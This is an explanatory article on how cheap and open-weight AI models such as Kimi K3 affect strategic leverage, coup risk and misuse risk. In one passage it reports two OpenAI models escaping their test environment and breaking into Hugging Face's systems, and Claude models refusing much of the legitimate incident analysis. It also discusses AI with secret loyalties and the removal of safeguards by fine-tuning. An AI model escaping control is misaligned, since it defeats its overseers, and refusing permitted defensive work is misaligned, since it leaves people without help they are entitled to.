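# How widespread access to low-cost advanced AI models affects strategic power and security risk

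## What cheap and widely available AI means

Advanced AI models are programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and complete long tasks with little supervision. In the early 2020s, the best models ran only on their makers' computers, and customers used them over the internet. By late 2026, several Chinese companies were publishing strong models that anyone could download, and prices had fallen even at companies that did not release their models. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how this affects security and strategic power, meaning the ability of a state or company to get its way with others.

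A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the label within months. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many other developers and users.

Discussions of "cheap and widely available" AI often conflate a low price for using a model with the freedom to download it and the ability to build one. An organization can easily have one of these without the others. A small accounting firm can pay a few dollars to have a model draft its letters without owning a copy of the model. A university can download a copy for free but have no computer large enough to run it. Neither organization could build a new model.

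### Training, running and price

A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers and takes a great deal of computing. Running the finished model takes far less computing per request, but the total grows with the number of requests.

*Compute* means the chips and processing time needed to train or run a model. The compute used to run models has become more important. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models use extra compute to work through intermediate steps before answering, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A hard question can therefore cost much more than an easy one put to the same model.

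Developers charge by the *token*, a fragment of text. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, equates a token to roughly three or four characters of English in its *Model Pricing*. Customers pay a higher rate for the tokens the model produces than for the tokens they send in.

Claude Fable 5.2, a leading American model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists Kimi K3, a downloadable model, at $3 and $15 on Moonshot's own service. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 and $10. If a law firm submits ten million tokens of documents (about seventy novels) and gets back two million tokens of analysis, it pays $160 for Fable 5.2, $60 for Kimi K3 or $40 for K3.1 Pro, before tax and discounts.

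It would be a mistake to put that gap down to openness. OpenAI charges the same $2 and $10, for shorter inputs, for GPT-6 Sol, which nobody outside the company can download. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, also closed and also at $2 and $10, stood first in the late-November ranking that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) took from Arena, a site where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 27th. (Votes of this kind measure taste more than ability.)

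List prices also don't account for how many tokens a model needs. If one model uses four times as many output tokens as another to reach the same answer, a quarter of the price per token saves nothing on output. Sellers can also change their prices. OpenAI describes its rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional and promised it only through November 21, 2026.

### Closed services, open weights and safeguards

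A *closed model* is one that people can use only through a service its developer controls. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can withdraw access at any time, while people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it but have to provide the computing power themselves.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers release the weights but keep back the training data or the full code, which a user would need to reproduce the model from scratch. Someone with the weights can still *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A hospital might do this to make a general model better at reading its own referral letters.

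*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to prevent harmful use. They work very differently for models that a company hosts and models that users download. A company that hosts a model can monitor and restrict its use. Anthropic, for example, by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, passes many questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, and lets vetted professionals apply for fuller access. Once a user has downloaded a model, the developer loses that control, and protection depends on what the developer built into the model.

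The developer of an open-weight model has to do its protective work before release. Özcan and colleagues report that users can fine-tune away built-in safeguards with minimal cost and effort, and that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. Moonshot tried to get around this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The effect looks modest. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released version solves 81% of the problems in one security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions.

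Building a model remains a separate matter, but *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers a partial short cut. It spares the maker some of the work of discovery, but it still takes compute and requires a stronger model to copy from. It also makes a model's origin harder to define. A US order keeps the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, find it unclear how the order applies to models that other firms trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Their example is Nemotron, from the American chip maker Nvidia.

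### Who can withhold what

*Leverage* is the power to change another party's behavior by threatening to withhold something it needs. A *cut-off* ends a user's, company's or country's access to a model. A party's leverage depends on which layer it controls and on whether the user rents a closed model or holds a copy of an open one.

| Layer | Who can withhold it | What a closed-model customer can lose | What a holder of weights can lose |
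|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers and the governments that control their exports | Nothing directly, though a shortage at the developer can mean higher prices or tighter limits | New and replacement chips; installed ones keep working |
| Cloud (rented computers in a data centre) | The cloud company and its government | The service, if the developer has no other host | The rented machines, but the same file runs elsewhere |
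| Model service | The developer and its government | The whole model, or particular abilities | Nothing, if the copy runs on other machines |
| Updates | The developer and its government | New versions, and old ones that the developer retires | New versions only |

The difference between the last two columns affects Moonshot's customers. The company plans to retire its older K2 models from its paid service by the end of December 2026. Businesses that built their software around that service will have to switch to something else, but those that downloaded K2's weights can keep using them. Customers of closed models don't have that option. When Claude Fable 5 became unavailable for a time, according to notices on Anthropic's product page, customers had to wait for it to return or use something else.

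Users who have a model's weights still need hardware, electricity, and engineers who can keep the system running and secure. Hardware is the most expensive of these. The files for Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about fifty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. By Metro Libre's figures, K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. This reduces the computation, but the machine must keep the rest readily accessible because the next token may use different ones. On a download page for Dell customers, the compatible hardware listed for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that downloaded weights give users independence from a supplier and control over their own data, but require very powerful hardware.

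Most users will not buy such a server. They can rent an open-weight model from a company other than its developer. NVIDIA (2026), for example, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service. Competition between hosts makes losing access to any one of them less disruptive. The developer keeps some control through the licence. According to Metro Libre, a company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms may have limited effect. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted open-weight models from the American company Meta even though the licence forbade it.

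Someone who has Kimi K3 but never receives another release keeps the model but falls behind everyone who gets the updates. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end. On the company's own test of long programming tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2% in about three months. Developers may also not be able to decide alone whether to publish new releases. Brand and Lambert describe a proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad. They thought the alarm about it was overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology, but they add that many observers see it as a framework for tighter control later.

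### From 2023 to Kimi K3

Around 2023, many people expected that only a few rich companies would have advanced AI, because better models required more compute than most could afford. CNN's coverage of Kimi K3, collected in The Week's *AI*, still treats it as conventional wisdom that leading AI requires heavy spending on data centres and advanced chips.

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, calls the first open model to approach the frontier. Llama 2 still trailed the best closed models. The *capability lag* is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that put this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

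In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek shifted opinion by releasing R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to a closed model OpenAI had announced at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead again within months with new closed models, and DeepSeek then nearly caught up by updating R1. Moonshot released Kimi K2 that July.

The Chinese releases of 2026 were much larger. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each had 1.6 trillion parameters and led other Chinese models until the summer, according to the Reuters report in Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16. Within a day it had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web-interface programming, a first for a Chinese model, The Wire China reported. The timing helped because, as Fortune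 (2026) noted, businesses around the world were increasingly questioning the cost of using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 before releasing the weights on July 27, with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run models at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). The company again sold access first with K3.1 Pro, from October 23, and released the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the average capability lag since January 2026 at four months.

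The 2023 expectation was therefore wrong about who would be able to use advanced AI, but more accurate about who would make it. Several Chinese companies have joined the American ones, making more developers than many people foresaw, but only organisations with a lot of compute can train models at this scale. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

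### Five views of the consequences

Some people welcome the spread of cheap AI because it weakens the control that a few developers and their home governments have, especially over *middle powers*, states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer. Others fear that it will help attackers, and they ask how much *marginal risk* each release carries, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already create. Sceptics of both positions think power will stay concentrated however cheap models become, because whoever has the most compute can run more copies and train the next model sooner. Some also worry that a country that replaces American services with Chinese model weights will still depend on a foreign supplier. Others largely assume that advanced AI will spread widely, and want society to prepare during the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a dangerous capability's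 first appearance and its wide availability.

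## The view that cheap AI weakens the hold of a few developers

People who welcome cheap AI on political grounds rely on an old argument about trade. A seller can threaten to cut off customers who cannot easily buy elsewhere, which gives those customers a reason to keep the seller happy. The threat loses most of its force once they find another source. On this view, models like Kimi K3 matter because they give customers of closed models an alternative.

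### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic statement of the argument. It describes two ways in which trade strengthens a state. The *supply effect* is the benefit of the goods themselves, which may be useful in a war. The *influence effect* comes from a trading partner's fear of losing the trade. It grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find a replacement. Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe illustrates the influence effect. Germany bought a large part of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for very little of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

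Hirschman's book drew little attention when it was published, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, and only recently came back into fashion. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested its predictions on modern trade data. Their measure of one country's power over another gives more weight to imports that the buyer would struggle to replace. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This result concerns trade in general and offers little direct evidence about AI, but it counts against assuming that the biggest economy has the most leverage.

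In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye divide dependence into *sensitivity*, the harm a disruption does before the victim adjusts, and *vulnerability*, the harm that continues after the victim has adjusted. A country that imports all its oil is very sensitive to an embargo, but it is not very vulnerable if its power stations can burn coal at slightly higher cost. Vulnerability matters more for lasting leverage because a government can often wait out a short shock.

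In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. Banks join because other banks already use it, so traffic concentrates in one hub that no bank can realistically leave. A state with legal authority over such a hub and the right domestic institutions can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or shut others out (the *chokepoint effect*). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT. With the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over records about foreigners, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut other states off.

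A closed AI service is like a hub in some ways, since the developer's government may be able to demand records of requests from around the world or order the service to stop. The US government seems to have found the legal means, since its order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, as The Next Web reported.

But AI services lack much of SWIFT's lock-in. A bank cannot leave SWIFT on its own because it needs the network to reach other banks, whereas a law firm can switch AI models alone and the new model will work just as well. Farrell and Newman accept that their theory applies only weakly to markets like this, and give oil as an example, because it has so many sellers that no single point of control exists. An open-weight model that anyone can host is more like oil than SWIFT, because it too can have many sellers.

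Farrell and Newman also expect states to look for ways to avoid depending on hubs once others start exploiting them. They note that the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chip makers after the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from US supply chains. Hirschman had come to a similar view in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), where he criticized himself for having overlooked how hard the weaker party will work to escape. He reasoned that the dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly while the dominant one is occupied with other matters.

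### What a cut-off costs

The strength of a threat therefore depends on the victim's next best option. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much.

Suppose a company gets a net benefit of 100 a year from a frontier service. If it is cut off and has no substitute, it loses 100 a year. If it can instead switch to an open-weight model with a net benefit of 80 a year, and switching costs 5 in staff time and lost work, it loses 25 in the first year (100 − 80 + 5) and 20 in each later year. Over three years, it loses 65 instead of 300.

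Those figures also limit what the supplier can demand. A company facing a one-year cut-off would give up to 25 to avoid it. Without the substitute, it would give up to four times as much.

In Keohane and Nye's terms, the substitute hardly changes the company's sensitivity, because its staff still cannot work on the morning of the cut-off, even if they might switch to another model the following month. The substitute reduces the company's vulnerability, even if the company never uses it, because both sides know it is available.

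A longer capability lag makes the substitute worse and the threat stronger. Suppose that each month by which the open model trails the closed one takes 5 off its yearly value to this company. A lag of four months, which is Epoch AI's average for the period since January 2026, gives the substitute worth 80 in the example. Other lags give other losses:

| Capability lag | Yearly value of the substitute | Loss in the first year | Loss in each later year |
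|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 months | 80 | 25 | 20 |
| 8 months | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| 12 months | 40 | 65 | 60 |
| 20 months | 0 | 100 | 100 |

(In the last row the company has no reason to switch, so it doesn't pay the 5.)

The value lost by using an older model won't rise in a straight line with the length of the lag, and it will differ between users. An agency that translates restaurant menus might not notice a lag of a year, while a firm competing to find new drug candidates might lose most of a model's value if it trails by three months. A supplier or government would therefore gain more leverage by threatening customers like the drug firm.

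The example also shows that cheap AI weakens a supplier's hold only if the supplier cannot withhold the cheap model. If the frontier supplier cuts its price, raising the customer's net benefit from 100 to 110 while the substitute stays at 80, the first-year loss from a cut-off rises from 25 to 35. The customer is better off but also more dependent, as Hirschman's account would predict, since influence grows with the partner's gain from the trade.

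How much an open-weight model protects a customer also depends on who makes the threat. Suppose a second American company sells a closed model worth 97 to the same customer, with the same switching cost of 5. If the first company cuts the customer off, the customer loses only 8 in the first year and 3 in each later year. The open-weight model adds no protection, because the second closed model is a better substitute. But if the US government orders both companies to stop serving the customer, the customer loses access to both closed models. The loss is then 25 with the open-weight model and 100 without it. So where closed developers already compete, open weights mainly reduce the leverage of the government that can give orders to all of them.

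### Prices, rules and government orders

Customers first notice the alternative to closed models through price. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, reports that Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, dropped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. An American founder told Frank that open models had cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to zero. That figure presumably excludes the cost of the computer and electricity. Companies with very large bills from closed models have started to ration their use of those models.

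These stories come from a strong supporter of open models, and they show only that some customers leave closed developers, not that those developers charge less as a result. OpenAI and Google sell closed models at the same rates that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is consistent with open models holding prices down, but competition between OpenAI and Google could have the same effect.

Developers also exert control through their terms of use. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites an Anthropic policy that meant the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. Complaining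 worked in this case, but a company has more reason to listen to customers who can leave.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help analyze the break-in, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. The company then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). GLM-5.2 didn't have to be better than Claude in general to be useful, because it only had to do the work that Claude refused.

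If a developer suddenly withdraws access to its model, a hospital that has already tested and installed an open model can switch to it in a day or so, but one that still has to choose a model, find a host and rewrite its software could take months. Protection therefore depends partly on the customer, who has to spend money in advance on a model it may never need. The customer also has to keep testing that model, since one installed in January may be well behind newer models by December.

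A further difficulty is that a government can give orders to cloud providers based in its country as well as to model developers. A French company that rents Kimi K3 from an American cloud provider no longer depends on a closed developer, but its provider is still subject to American law. Washington could order the provider to stop serving the company or to hand over the company's records. Neither order would have much effect if the company rented from a European host or ran the model itself.

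For governments without large data centers, open weights may be the only realistic way to run a capable model under their own control. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Most states have little prospect of training a frontier model, but many could download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and institutions. Gomes adds that cheap access to a commercial service would not give them the same control, because their national data would pass through a foreign provider.

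The political part of the argument follows from the economic part. A supplier's government rarely has to threaten openly. If tax offices and hospitals run on an American service, ministers will hesitate before fining an American technology company or opposing Washington in a trade dispute. A usable substitute gives them less reason to give way. This is plausible, but the support for it comes mostly from trade and finance, and it is hard to observe a minister deciding not to do something. A substitute also leaves the supplier's government with some influence, since in the worked example it is still worth making some concessions to avoid a loss of 20 a year.

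### Seizure of power within a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a related argument about power within a single state. It examines how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take control of a government, including an established democracy.

Anyone who seizes power today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. AI systems that could do this work would remove the need to persuade people. Davidson and colleagues see three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

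The danger relevant to cheap AI is exclusive access to advanced systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate the size of the advantage from a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will be able to carry out about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems use computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each roughly as capable as a top expert. This range is very wide and depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. Even at the low end, a chief executive or head of state with exclusive access would have a private staff larger than most civil services.

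Sharing capabilities widely would reduce that advantage. If opposition parties, courts, auditors and reporters have AI of similar quality, they can look for signs of a plot and plan a response. If several developers have similar models, a government can buy from more than one and use one developer's systems to check another's. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues oppose merging frontier development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A project without competitors would have less incentive to share its best models, and the government and the military would have no other supplier of frontier AI. They acknowledge that a single project could also have benefits, such as tighter security and less pressure to race.

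This is not a case for publishing everything. Davidson and colleagues recommend different treatment for different abilities:

- Strategy and general office work should be public wherever possible.
- Hacking abilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, and to others later.
- Abilities in AI research should go to a developer's employees and to outside auditors.
- Military abilities should stay restricted, with several public bodies watching over them.

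An open-weight release cannot follow a scheme like this, because it gives everyone all of the model's abilities at once. The developer can try to leave some abilities out, as Moonshot did with hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the modest results suggest this is difficult. Closed models could provide much of what Davidson and colleagues want if enough independent people had access to the best ones.

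A model a few months old may also not be enough to stop a coup. Davidson and colleagues expect progress to speed up greatly once AI can do AI research better than people can. A model four months old might then be far less capable than the newest one. They also point out that sharing a model does not make actors equally capable if only a few have the compute to get the best results from it. An opposition party running a good open model on one server would be better off than one with no model, but it would still face an opponent running a million copies.

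### The July 2026 letter and the research commons

The argument for open models became a public campaign in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley, and reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. OpenAI signed later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the total at 235 by August 2.

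The signatories compare open-weight models with the open-source software of the 1980s, which went on to support most of the internet. They argue that the United States will lead in AI by getting it into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that a single frontier model cannot do this. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider.

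The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers, a concern close to Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint. They concede that open weights carry real risks but oppose a ban, partly because they expect open models to help defenders against cyberattacks. They want policymakers to widen access to compute, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid early restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying from closed models.

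The letter's focus on American leadership, though, is in tension with the hope that open models will free other countries from American influence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter by claiming that open models "enable sovereignty". If American open models became the world's standard, foreign users would have less to fear from being cut off but would still rely on American developers for updates, which the signatories presumably see as an advantage.

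Konwinski is more concerned with who gets to make and study frontier models. Training one costs billions of dollars, and the universities behind many of the early breakthroughs can barely get access to the systems that followed. So scientists who want to work at the frontier have to join one of a few private companies or accept its conditions. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier" and contrasts it with the internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built protocols that anyone could use without permission.

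Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He proposes a research commons, a shared institution with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. Researchers could work there without giving up their independence. His argument is partly about safety. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes, and Konwinski thinks AI needs the same.

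A commons would also address a weakness in the substitution argument, which relies on somebody continuing to release good open models. At present this depends largely on a handful of Chinese companies and on what their government permits. If they stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month. In the worked example, the substitute would fall from 80 to 60 in four months, and the yearly loss from a cut-off would double to 40. A publicly funded developer could keep releasing models when it no longer suited companies to do so. But Konwinski admits that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest private labs, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers toward ideas the labs have overlooked. That may well produce good science, though it is less certain to produce a model only four months behind the frontier.

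Many of the letter's signatories would make money from cheap models, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asks whether their support is genuine. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers. Replit and many smaller signatories sell applications built on models, so cheaper models would lower their costs. Anthropic, which did not sign, notes that harmless open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", and the chip and cloud companies sell that compute. Customers who pay less for models have more to spend on it, and the wider access to compute that the letter requests would also bring these companies business.

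The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Replit gains from cheap models because it depends on model suppliers, so its interest is a small piece of evidence that the dependence is real. The interests also don't all lie on one side. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that critics accused Anthropic of wanting to protect its closed models from competition, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell closed models.

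The signatories' interests are more useful for understanding what the letter leaves out. It discusses dependence on a few model developers at length but barely mentions dependence on a few chip makers or data center owners, several of which signed it. The most persuasive support for the narrower claim about models comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to deny it. Amodei disputed the letter's claims about safety but agreed that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases".

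## The view that spreading capability creates new security risks

Most people who fear the spread of advanced AI accept that downloadable models make customers such as hospitals more independent, because the supplier cannot cut them off. They object that everyone who downloads a model gets the same independence, including the few who would use it to attack a power grid or release a disease.

### Why a release is hard to control

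Cheap AI increases the number of people who can do serious harm. Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that, for several hundred dollars, anyone can use models that outperform all but the best human programmers. Experienced hackers can use such models to work faster and hit more targets. The larger worry is that people who previously lacked the skill or money to mount an attack could now do so.

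Cheap closed models can have this effect too, but their developers can monitor use and ban attackers, which they can't do once attackers run a downloaded model themselves. Chan also fears "safety arbitrage", in which attackers seek out whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Open weights make this easier because attackers can still use old releases, including those from developers who have since become more careful.

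*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but hundreds of versions without safeguards still appeared. Only one person needs the skill to make such a version, because everyone else can download it.

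Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than defences that developers add afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it was ten times as effective against harmful retraining, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can still find a copy elsewhere.

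A mistaken release is much harder to correct than a mistaken delay. If a developer holds back a harmless model for six months, users lose six months of benefits, whereas a dangerous model, once published, remains a danger for as long as anyone keeps a copy and has a use for it.

Theft could have the same result. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

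### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that *n* actors have a dangerous capability, and that each independently has a chance *q* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one particular actor does not cause a catastrophe is 1 − *q*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 0.01%, or one in 10,000, the formula gives these approximate results:

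| Actors | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Each actor here poses little danger alone and would take 10,000 years on average to cause a catastrophe. But their combined risk rises almost in proportion to their number until it gets close to certainty. A society with 10,000 actors would have to cut *q* to a tenth of its previous value to be as safe as it would be with 1,000.

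The 0.01% is illustrative because nobody has measured *q* for catastrophes involving AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, warns against calculations that make catastrophic risk look precise and recommends examining the pathways to disaster instead. This warning is a good reason to distrust any particular percentage. The relationship between risk and the number of actors is more robust, but it depends on three assumptions.

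### Testing the assumptions

The formula wrongly uses the same *q* for every actor. Suppose the first 1,000 actors each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the next 9,000 are accountants, students and hospitals with a chance of one in a million each. Adding the 9,000 raises the yearly risk from 9.5% to 10.3%, whereas it would rise to 63% if they were as dangerous as the first 1,000. A model's download count is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

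People who gain dangerous capabilities through AI could also be more willing to use them than those who already had them. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so rarely go together. Someone who can release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. If a model could guide an angry, untrained person through the same work, that protection would disappear.

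Amodei takes seriously the objection that such people may never try, because a biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and could take months of patient work. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over several years and across millions of people, partly because ideological terrorists can be very patient.

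*q* also changes over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of misuse depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them, and so rejects comparing AI to a throw of dice with a set probability of disaster. This is more reassuring about closed models than open ones.

The assumption that actors succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. Suppose attackers can succeed only when some widely used software has a serious flaw, which happens one year in ten, and that in such a year each of 10,000 actors has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each actor's average chance is still 0.01% a year, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%, because nine years in ten are safe. The bad year, however, would have around ten catastrophes, and a country might find it much harder to survive ten in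 one year than ten spread over a decade.

The formula also leaves out improvements in defence. An attacker has to want a catastrophe, persist with the plan and get past everyone trying to stop it. If 1% of actors have the motive, 10% of those persist and 10% of those succeed, *q* is 0.01%. If better policing and security halve both the chance of persisting and the chance of succeeding, *q* falls to 0.0025%, and the yearly risk from 10,000 actors drops from 63% to 22%. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, similarly argues that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders.

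Defences could improve quickly once an attack had frightened people. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander expects small attacks to come before large ones, because he thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists are also bad at it, and the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state incidents is zero. Alexander thinks that once an AI-assisted attack had killed even two people, governments would panic and ban everything. He is therefore content to wait, and he thinks campaigning for a ban in advance would fail anyway.

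Alexander also gives the best argument against this, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attempted attack while AI offers only a little help. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. Even so, a ban after the first attack would leave existing models in circulation, including the one the attacker used. Waiting until then is safe only if the models already available are too weak to help with a much worse attack.

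### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom argues that they have avoided drawing a black one so far by luck.

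Bostrom's main example, a world with "easy nukes", applies the many-actors argument to a very large number of actors. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his example, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass. The secret would have got out eventually, and Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

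The hypothesis itself is more general. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems;
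- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

The more damage a single attack can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, even if some bombers succeeded. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Preventing that would require stopping every such team.

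Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A period of vulnerability can also end if someone invents an affordable protection. His paper is not about open-weight models, and applying it to them requires the further claim that a model will turn some very destructive act from a hard task into an easy one.

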